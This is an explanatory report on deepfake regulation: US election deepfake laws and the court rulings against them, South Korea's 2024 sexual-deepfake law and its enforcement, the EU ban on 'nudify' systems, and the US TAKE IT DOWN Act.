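A false statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerned a local water board member who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Congress had made such lies a crime in the Stolen Valor Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. The Supreme Court struck the Act down, and in 2013 Congress replaced it with one limited to people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

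Governments may still punish some falsehoods, but not for falsity alone. A politician who sues for defamation must show that a false statement of fact damaged their reputation and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result.

The officials who write and enforce election laws are often candidates themselves, so a rule against deceptive attacks on politicians gives them a tool against their critics. Exaggerated attacks are also hard to distinguish from deceptive ones. Voters can hear the target's response, and judges generally prefer that remedy to a ban.

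### Kohls v. Bonta

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. The ad used an AI copy of her voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody. Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said the ad should be illegal.

AB 2839 changed after that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) listed it as an ordinary bill in early July, but the final text (2024) was an urgency measure that took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say that legislators, working with Newsom's office, also replaced an exemption for satire with the labelling rule. Newsom signed both bills on September 17, and Kohls sued within minutes.

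Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, a month before the presidential election. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, joined the case with the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, the video platform Rumble and X Corp.

Mendez decided the platform law, AB 2655, first. On August 5, 2025, he ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, which bars states from holding platforms liable as publishers, because removing, labelling and reviewing other people's posts is what publishers do. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) leaves the free-speech claims against the law undecided. The order protects only X and Rumble, but California then agreed not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects.

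He struck down AB 2839 on August 29, on free-speech grounds, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). California won part of the argument. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes threaten it, citing the state's expert and a fake phone call to New Hampshire voters. The law failed because of its means:

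- It covered fakes that harmed a candidate but left alone fakes that flattered one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- It required only likely harm, where defamation and fraud require actual harm, and it let almost anybody sue.
- California had not shown that existing laws on defamation and privacy, fact-checking or public education would fail.
- The satire label had to be so large that it would fill the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke".

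He also found the law too vague. California had argued that the Harris video was a parody the law did not cover, but had earlier told the court that a voter could have thought it was real.

Mendez suggested narrower versions that would ban demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

California appealed on September 19, 2025. X Corp. says the appeal concerns only AB 2655, so the ruling against AB 2839 appears to be final. Both sides had filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit by March 2026, and the timeline kept by Kohls's lawyers lists no decision.

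### The Minnesota cases

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, brought a similar suit in Minnesota ten days after he sued in California. Franson's chamber had passed the law with no votes against it.

Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She reasoned that Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law didn't cover them and posed no threat to him. She also excluded testimony from the state's misinformation expert, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, because he had used an AI model to help write it and it cited articles that don't exist.

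On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld the district judge's decision, so Minnesota can keep enforcing the law while the case continues. The court agreed that Kohls lacked standing, the legal requirement that a plaintiff face a real injury (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). Franson lost because she waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for urgent relief (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*).

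X Corp. sued Minnesota separately in 2025. That July, Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled in the Kohls case, but let its Section 230 claim proceed (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December she declined to rule in X's favour because it had shown no injury and she thought it unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly itself (FindLaw). X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Attorney General Keith Ellison asked her to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

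Minnesota's ban is therefore still in force, unlike the two California laws, but no judge has decided whether it violates the First Amendment. It is at least as vulnerable as AB 2839 in one respect, because it has no exception for labeled deepfakes. But it is also narrower, because it requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the election and doesn't let every viewer sue.

### Hawaii and Montana

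Courts have since struck down laws in two more states. Hawaii's law prohibited distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. Nearly all campaign speech is meant to change how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in January 2026, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute welcomed the decision as a victory for satire.

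Montana's *SB 25* (2025) looked safer. It applied only in the 60 days before voting began and only to people and groups working in an official election capacity, and it allowed deepfakes that carried a disclosure. But it also covered anyone who "should have known" that an item was a deepfake.

The test case came from Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator whose political committee mailed AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges to criticise their votes. The mailers drew three complaints. According to a press release from Bartel's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), Montana's election regulator conceded that the mailers were satire on the eve of a hearing in August 2026. In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee and found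 that the law violated the First Amendment, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### How much harm election deepfakes have done

Whether the alarm over election deepfakes is a moral panic depends on how large it is relative to the measured harm. That harm was small in 2024, when most of these laws were passed.

The best-known American case was the fake call that Mendez cited. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call, Steve Kramer, $6 million, and New Hampshire prosecuted him under laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Officials could thus act against him without a deepfake statute, although a jury acquitted him of the state charges in 2025.

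NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* counted at least two major misleading deepfakes of candidates by August 2024. That December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's big elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral AI fakes during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they had changed a result.

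Experiments show that deepfakes can deceive people. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a fake scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Many believed the video, but about as many believed the same story as text or audio. Mendez relied on the state's expert when he found that deepfakes can influence voters, which is a weaker claim than saying they have changed an election.

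State laws might explain why deceptive deepfakes were scarce in the 2024 US elections. That would be hard to show, because fewer than half the states had such a law by November and deceptive deepfakes were also scarce in other countries.

Election deepfakes in 2025 and 2026 have been better made than earlier ones and have come more often from parties and candidates. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. In the United States, Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying aloud a quote he had given to a reporter. In November, Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican running for the Senate, released a video in which an AI version of Senator Jon Ossoff mocked farmers (Intelligibberish, *Deepfakes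 Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed*, 2026). Ossoff had said none of it, and a small caption disclosed the use of AI.

By June 2026, the law firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) was warning campaigns about imitations "almost indistinguishable" from real people. These examples show that campaigns now use deepfakes openly, but they don't show that the fakes change many votes. Researchers have had only a few weeks to study the November 2026 midterms, so evidence from 2024 may understate what current tools can do.

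### The defenders' reply

Supporters can argue for these laws even if deepfakes are rare. Public Citizen warns that someone could release a deepfake hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so a fake that changed a few hundred votes would have been enough to reverse the result.

Supporters of these laws can cite Slovakia as an example. Two days before its 2023 election, during a legal ban on campaigning, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case, doubted that the recording decided the election and pointed to years of distrust and pro-Russian messaging.

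Concern that a last-minute deepfake could change an election result is reasonable, since rare events can be serious and a changed result would be very hard to detect afterwards. But the laws are poorly suited to this scenario. California's AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to act, so a platform could lawfully leave up a fake posted the night before the vote until the polls had closed. Criminal penalties like Minnesota's might deter a campaign or a known consultant, but they would do little to deter people using anonymous or foreign accounts.

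### Labels compared with bans

Most states allow political deepfakes that carry a label, and their rules usually apply in the 90 days before an election. MultiState lists four states that ban deceptive ones even with a label: Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas.

Label requirements have a stronger legal case than bans, because the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Labels also leave the speech available. Even so, judges struck down California's AB 2839 and the Hawaii and Montana laws, all of which had some provision for disclaimers. Judge Mendez refused to apply the more lenient campaign-finance standard to comedians.

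The rules most likely to survive are therefore those that only require campaigns and political committees to label their own paid advertisements. California's AB 2355, for example, requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. These groups already have to disclose who paid for their ads, and the rules don't cover satirists who post videos.

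It's less clear that labels work. Collins's advertisement had a small caption as its label, and anyone who missed it heard what sounded like Ossoff insulting farmers. In an experiment, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University found that labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had made the advertisement, even when the use of AI was harmless. That might discourage campaigns from using deepfakes, but it also penalises honest uses and gives dishonest campaigns a reason not to comply.

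A ban would stop a labelled fake like Collins's, if the ban survived in court. The ban most likely to survive would cover only lies about how, when and where to vote. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. That ban could cover a call telling people to stay at home, but not Collins's fake of Ossoff.

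## South Korea's 2024 law on sexual deepfakes

On September 26, 2024, South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, voted 241 to 0, with 8 abstentions, to make it a crime even to watch a sexual deepfake. The vote came thirty days after the president ordered an investigation. Sexual deepfakes were already spreading fast in South Korea, whereas deceptive election deepfakes were rare when American states began to ban them.

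### From Telegram to the Assembly

South Korea had punished people for distributing sexual deepfakes since 2020. The maximum sentence was five years, or seven for distributing them for profit, as Cho Seongpil reported in *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*. But prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the image, and it was legal to keep or watch one. Legislators knew about the second gap by 2022, when The Asia Business Daily's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* quoted one who wanted rules on buying, possessing and viewing deepfakes.

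The public paid little attention to sexual deepfakes before 2024, partly because most known victims were K-pop singers and other celebrities, according to Baek Mi-yeon and Park Bo-ram (2025). They wrote their report, *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. In 2024, cases came to light at Seoul National University, then at Inha University, and then among pupils at ordinary schools.

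According to Fortune (2024), in August police found a group on the messaging app Telegram whose 1,200 members shared deepfakes along with the victims' addresses and student IDs. A web page listing affected schools and universities drew 3 million views within days. President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation on August 27 and scheduled an emergency cabinet meeting for the next day. By September 6 the education ministry had counted 617 victims in schools since January, 588 of them students.

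Two committees approved the main bill and its companions on September 23 and 25, and the full Assembly voted on September 26. Jung Min-kyung (2024), in *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes*, reports that members passed 70 bipartisan bills that day but also fought over bills on broadcasting, unions and cash payments that Yoon had vetoed. The opposition failed to override any of the vetoes.

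The law took effect on October 16. It changed the penalties for deepfakes of adults as follows.

| Conduct | Law of 2020 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake without the person's consent | Up to 5 years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, if the maker meant to distribute it | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the purpose |
| Sharing it | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
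| Sharing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Buying, possessing, storing or watching it | No penalty | Up to 3 years or 30 million won (about $22,500) |

Companion bills raised the penalties for using sexual images to blackmail minors. They also made the state responsible for removing illegal images and helping victims.

### The dispute over "knowingly"

On September 25, the judiciary committee added the word "knowingly" to the clause on possession and viewing. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*, supporters of the change feared that the state might punish someone who had saved a file without realising it was an illegal deepfake. Opponents thought the word would clash with the wording of existing law. A neighbouring clause on secretly filmed sexual images carries the same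 three-year penalty for possession but doesn't contain the word. Judges comparing the two might have wondered whether the older clause covered people who did not know what they had.

Before the final vote, the opposition, which held a majority in the Assembly, proposed deleting the word "knowingly", and members agreed. Prosecutors should still have to prove awareness, because South Korea's general criminal code does not punish people who were unaware of the facts that make up an offence unless a statute expressly makes an exception, and the deepfake clause makes none. The Asia Business Daily therefore probably went too far in concluding that a person can now go to prison without knowing that a video is a deepfake. Korean courts do, however, convict people who suspect the truth and go ahead anyway.

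Korean members could amend the bill on the floor, unlike US House members voting under suspension of the rules. But they had about a day to consider a change to the part that affected the most people. Some reporters missed the change. Jung Min-kyung wrote that the parties had agreed to protect people who viewed deepfakes unknowingly, and *Rival lawmakers pass livelihood bills despite ongoing clash over media, union legislation* also described an offence that required awareness.

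### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

Korean police publish the number of suspects they have "caught", but they do not hold most of them in custody. English-language reports often call these people arrested or detained. Some of the published figures cover only deepfake offences and others cover all online sex crimes, so they don't form a single series.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake cases | 964 reports to police (180 in 2023) | 1,553 in that year's crackdown | Fewer than a year earlier, in the six months to May |
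| People caught | 506 by early November, for deepfakes | 3,557, for all online sex crimes | 1,506 in the six months to May, for all online sex crimes |
| Teenagers among them | 81% | Nearly half | 46.9% |
| Deepfake videos sent to the media regulator | 23,109 | 15,808 | 17,378 by the end of August |
| Victims helped by the national support centre | 1,807, for deepfakes | 3,052 aged 19 or under, for all digital sex crimes | Not yet published |

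The count of 506 suspects, 411 of them aged 10 to 19, comes from ABC News. The police figures for 2025 come from Jung Min-ho's *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026), and those for 2026 come from Jang's *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (2026). The regulator's figures come from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

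Teenagers' share of suspects seems to drop sharply after 2024, but the later figures include adults who run or use other kinds of illegal sites. Among deepfake suspects alone, more than 90% of those caught in 2025 were in their teens or twenties.

In November 2024 the Assembly allowed police to investigate digital sex crimes against adults undercover, which they could previously do only when the victims were minors. The bill received 272 votes from the 273 members present, according to *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024). It took effect in June 2025, and Jang reports that police have since gone undercover far more often. An undercover operation on Telegram led police to arrest an officer at a Seoul station in September 2026. They say he had made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew (Jung Da-hyun, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

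Less is known about what happens in court. Baek and Park cite court data on 87 people tried for deepfake offences between June 2020 and June 2024, under the old law. Judges sent 24 to prison, gave 34 suspended sentences and fined 14. Research on sentencing has covered mainly that period, so it doesn't establish whether judges have become stricter. Even a young offender can go to prison. In September 2026 a court in Incheon jailed a teenager who, while at middle school, had put five teachers' faces on nude photographs and posted them online (Seoul Shinmun, *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속*, 2026). He had also made images of six other people, including schoolgirls.

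The police totals combine people who made, shared, bought, kept or watched illegal material. They don't measure how often prosecutors use the new offence of possessing or watching a deepfake, which was the law's main innovation.

### What the rising counts measure

Reports of sexual deepfakes to police rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase probably came from changes in behaviour, since many victims had not reported these crimes before and police had often not pursued them. In 2023 police suspended 38.2% of their deepfake investigations, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes in general. Baek and Park write that many victims concluded that reporting was pointless.

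The support centre's figures show the effect of publicity more directly. It helped 781 deepfake victims in the first eight months of 2024, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024), and 1,807 over the whole year. So it helped more than a thousand people in the last four months, at over twice the earlier monthly rate. Some must have been victims of older images that they discovered or reported only after seeing the news.

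Changes in the law and in policing can also raise the counts without any change in offending. Once watching a sexual deepfake is a crime, police who seize one group administrator's phone may identify many new suspects from it. Undercover work also finds offences that no victim has reported.

Offending probably rose as well. The regulator received 1,913 deepfake videos in 2021, 3,574 in 2022 and 7,187 in 2023, so its caseload was roughly doubling each year before the scandal broke. The harm was real and growing, so "moral panic" describes this case poorly.

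In 2026 police recorded fewer deepfake offences than a year earlier and credited the tougher law and their own crackdown. But the regulator received more videos in eight months than in all of 2025, a pace that would beat the 2024 record. Both trends could be accurate, because police count the cases they open, while the regulator counts copies on foreign sites, including copies of old videos. A yearly survey asking a random sample of people whether anyone had made such an image of them would be a better guide to whether the law works.

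### Praise, criticism and replies

Supporters can point out that the Assembly acted within a month of the scandal and still fixed defects that had been known for years. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a maker meant to distribute an image. Baek and Park summarise a study of 129 defendants by Han Min-kyung, which found that courts read this intent requirement strictly and that it often decided whether they convicted. The government also funded support for victims. Support centres now operate in all 17 provinces and major cities, and the national centre and its partners share one telephone number.

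Han also faulted the Assembly for acting so fast that nobody studied how courts had applied the old law. Many of the images in her cases were crude edits that needed no AI. Another scholar in the report, Jeong Kyung-hwan, thinks the law should define more clearly what counts as illegal material and which purposes make someone guilty.

The law's quick passage also left gaps in it. The statute applies to someone who edits a photograph, video or recording of a real person. Baek and Park warn that it may not apply to someone who uses AI to produce a likeness from scratch. It doesn't cover someone who posts a victim's ordinary photograph beside a stranger's sex video to suggest that the victim is the person in the video.

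After a court in Goyang acquitted a man over AI-generated nudes, ten members of the Democratic Party proposed a bill that would also cover images of fictional people, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (2026). The bill would punish people who make, share, keep or watch such images. The United States Supreme Court rejected a narrower ban of this kind in 2002, which covered only images of children.

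The law's critics also worry about its effect on teenagers. At an Amnesty International forum in August 2026, speakers argued that punishment has limited value when so many suspects are minors in the juvenile justice system. Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime officer in Seoul, said many young suspects treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a serious offence. The standard reply is that courts can adjust the sentence to the offender's age, as the lawyer Chae Da-eun argued in 2022, when legislators were discussing penalties for viewers. The system does make some allowance for age. When police caught eight boys who had made deepfakes of girls at their middle school, they sent the four aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to juvenile court, according to Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

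Baek and Park doubt that schools could solve much of the problem by teaching teenagers the law, because an education ministry survey found that students already understood that deepfakes are criminal and hurt victims. Cho's evidence that teenagers don't know the law comes from suspects, who have a reason to plead ignorance, but the ministry surveyed students in general, who may differ from the few who offend. Baek and Park would rather teach pupils how to respond when a classmate becomes a victim, for example by reporting an image instead of passing it on or asking the victim about it. In November 2024 the government promised more compulsory lessons. In the ministry's survey, 85.5% of students wanted prevention education and better awareness, and 79.8% wanted swift and certain punishment, so many wanted both.

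The law is weakest against platforms, because it puts most of the pressure on individuals while much of the material sits on foreign servers. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58% of them. An official at the regulator told the forum that foreign sites rarely remove material on request and that Korea has no practical way to compel them. The regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block a site, but the material stays online. Emerald Expert Briefings' *Seoul's bid to curb deepfakes may have scant impact* (2024), published six days before the Assembly's vote, had already doubted that the government's measures would achieve much.

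The government has tried to close this gap in other ways. It promised heavier use of fines against platforms and planned to raise the number of people monitoring social media from 12 to 26. Companies that store temporary copies of websites must now stop illegal material from spreading, and police hope to use a new US removal rule against hosting firms there. South Korea has still not joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime, although the Council of Europe invited it in 2023.

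Political attention faded soon after the vote. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the Assembly impeached him, and a new government took office in 2025. Baek and Park note that the police campaign against deepfakes that began during the scandal ended in March 2025 without a public report on its overall results. The law remained in force after the change of government.

### The European Union's ban on "nudify" systems

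In 2026 the European Union pursued the same goal differently, by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, to ban "nudify" systems, which turn an ordinary picture of someone into a sexual one without consent. The European Parliament backed the ban on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the wording in May, and the ban applies from December 2, 2026. The same package postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the vote doesn't show how many members supported the ban itself.

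Korean prosecutors go after people who make or watch the images, while European regulators can go after companies that supply the software. The European approach could prevent images from being made, and it avoids punishing schoolchildren, but it would miss many offenders like those Korean courts have seen. Jo Hye-min's study of 152 Korean trial judgments, also summarised by Baek and Park, found that offenders had used a phone app in 13.8% of cases and Photoshop in 8.8%. In 22.6%, they had asked someone else, through social media or Telegram, to make the image. Regulators would also struggle to stop someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer.

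## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025

American schools had sexual deepfake cases almost a year before South Korea's scandal. In October 2023, classmates of two 14-year-old girls, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, used "nudify" software to turn ordinary social media pictures of the girls into fake nudes. Since 2022, federal law had let victims sue people who shared their intimate images, but it was unclear whether this covered images made with AI. In 2024 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, counted 29 states that had not made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes.

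### How the bill passed

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024. Berry and Mani testified at a hearing, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously. On September 25, Cruz asked the whole Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. In his speech (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024), he described a girl who spent a week begging her parents not to send her back to school, and a teenage boy, Gavin Guffey, who killed himself after a scammer threatened to share his intimate pictures. Cruz said 99 senators had no objection and told people watching at home to listen for the words "I object".

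Cory Booker, a Democrat from Mani's state, objected. He wanted a law without "unintended criminal consequences". Cruz answered that Booker's office had had the text for nearly two weeks, that the bill's criminal provisions copied language Booker had negotiated for another bill, and that an election was less than six weeks away. Mani said Booker had failed her.

Booker's objection changed the bill. Two months later he became a co-sponsor, as Fox (2024) reported in *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked*. The new draft applied the removal rule to more kinds of website and required platforms to explain users' rights more clearly. Booker had worried that the law would reach too far, but both changes strengthened the removal rule.

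The Senate passed the bill without objection on December 3, 2024. Ron Wyden, one of the two senators who had voted against FOSTA, let it pass despite his concerns. He warned, in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2024), that the bill might push messaging services to weaken their encryption and let people remove lawful speech. He called these "solvable issues" and regretted that the sponsors had not solved them. Under unanimous consent, he could not offer a correction and still let the bill pass that day, so his only alternative was to block it, as Booker had.

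Congressional leaders then put the bill in a year-end spending package, but House Republicans took it out. Democrats blamed the removal on Elon Musk and Donald Trump, who had attacked the package. The Senate passed the bill a second time on February 13, 2025, and in March First Lady Melania Trump began to campaign publicly for it.

The House moved quickly. A subcommittee held one hearing, about online harms in general, with four witnesses. Two came from organisations that fight sexual exploitation, one from a conservative think tank and one from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the removal rule. None came from a platform or a civil liberties group. The full Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 49 to 1 on April 8. It filed its report, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025), on April 28, the day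 the House voted. In it, Democrats complain that the majority rushed, and the report notes that the budget office had not finished its cost estimate.

All six members who spoke in the House debate supported the bill, according to Congressional Record (2025). One was Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, who had written the complaint about haste. He urged unanimous support and did not mention his complaint. The House passed the bill under suspension of the rules by 409 to 2. Both no votes came from Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). The Daily Dot's *Congress overwhelmingly passes bill criminalizing AI revenge videos* names them as Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025.

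### What the crime covers

The criminal part took effect immediately. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. An image is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, a woman's nipple, sexual fluids or sexual conduct. A person is identifiable if the image appears with their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

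The Act defines an AI-made or altered image as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from a real image of the particular person it depicts. The 2003 law has a similar "indistinguishable" test, but an image can meet it by looking like a real child, without depicting a particular one. The Act's crime therefore has an identifiable victim, which the 1996 ban did not require.

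| | Real image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy | The person did not consent to publication |
| Adult: three further elements | The person had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; the publisher meant to cause harm, or caused it | The same three |
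| Minor | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone sexually | The same |
| Longest sentence for publishing | 2 years (adult), 3 years (minor) | The same |
| Longest sentence for threatening to publish | 2 years (adult), 3 years (minor) | 18 months (adult), 30 months (minor) |

Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication. The Act exempts police work, good-faith reports of abuse, medical and educational uses, and people who post images of themselves. It also excludes anything that counts as child pornography or obscenity under the older statutes, so prosecutors still use those statutes for the worst images of children.

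This part of the Act has a fairly good chance in court. Since 2019 the supreme courts of several states, including Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota, have upheld similar laws on real images, mostly because the laws protect privacy and cover little speech of public interest. Those courts did not rule on forgeries, which reveal nothing private, but forgeries still injure a real person, as morphed pictures of children do, and the Act requires harm or an intent to cause it.

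Some of the Act's wording is still loose. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a judge might not count sending an image to one person as publishing it. The exception for voluntary exposure "in a public or commercial setting" is also ambiguous. Jess Miers (2025), a law professor, argues in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that it could refer to the body parts shown rather than the particular image, which might leave a sex worker who had ever sold explicit pictures unprotected when someone leaked a private one. She also objects that people can go to prison because they "should have known" a picture was private, a lower standard than public figures must meet to win a defamation suit.

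Members of Congress overstated what the bill would criminalize. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, told the House about a teacher who had used yearbook photographs to make explicit AI images of his students, and said the bill would have made all his actions criminal. But the Act punishes only publishing and threats to publish, so it would not apply to a teacher who made such pictures and kept them to himself. The morphing clause of 1996 probably already covered the teacher Bilirakis described, if the pictures showed sexual conduct. Unlike the Act, South Korea's 2024 law punishes people who make, keep or watch a sexual deepfake.

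### How notice and removal works

Platforms had a year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process and explain it to users in plain language. A request is valid if it is in writing and contains four things:

1. the signature of the person shown, or of someone they have authorised;
2. an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform judge this;
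4. contact details.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours of receiving the request. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any "known identical copies". Miers thinks this amounts to a duty to scan for copies. The words "known" and "reasonable" soften it, and many large platforms already match files by their digital fingerprints. A cropped or re-edited version isn't identical, so victims seem to need a new request to have it removed.

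The safe harbour protects a platform from liability when it removes an image in good faith because the image appears unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful. A platform that leaves an image up after an honest mistake has no similar protection, although the FTC must show that it failed to "reasonably comply". The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so a victim whose request a platform ignores can complain to the agency but can't sue the platform under the Act.

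The rule covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and any site whose regular business includes publishing nonconsensual intimate images. It also covers nonprofit platforms, though the FTC usually has no power over them. Email and internet access providers are exempt. So are sites that mostly choose their own content and merely allow comments, which Miers takes to mean services like Netflix and news sites.

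It isn't certain that the Act's removal rule covers deepfakes, which gave the Act its name. The criminal part mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service noted that judges usually assume different words mean different things, so a court might confine the duty to real images. It also gave a good reason to think the duty covers forgeries, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped lead the bill, offered an amendment to settle the point, but the committee rejected it 28 to 22.

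### False complaints, encryption and the FTC

Critics raised four main objections before the House vote, the most serious of which was about false complaints. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the copyright law on which the TAKE IT DOWN Act was loosely modeled, lets the person who posted something answer a complaint and have the material restored. It also makes people liable for knowingly false complaints. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. It also does not require complainants to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, or require anyone to tell the person who posted an image why it was removed.

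The Act gives platforms a financial incentive to remove a picture even when they doubt the complaint. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a picture is what the complainant says. If the FTC pursued every failure to remove, keeping the picture would carry an expected penalty of about $530, which is more than almost any single post earns a platform. Removing it would cost nothing. In practice the FTC will pursue very few failures, so the incentive is weaker than this, but it always favours removal. California's AB 2655 created the same incentive for election deepfakes.

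The removal rule also lacks the limits that Congress placed on the crime. In February 2025 a group of civil liberties organisations, including TechFreedom and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, told senators that the exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern did not apply to removal. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes their letter, in which they called the removal rule "likely unconstitutional". A platform might therefore have to take down a news photograph even though publishing it is not a crime under the Act.

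The next objection, from Wyden, concerned end-to-end encryption. Only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message, so the company cannot find an image that someone complains about. The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and its definition of a covered platform includes the word "messages". EFF warned that some companies might abandon encryption to comply.

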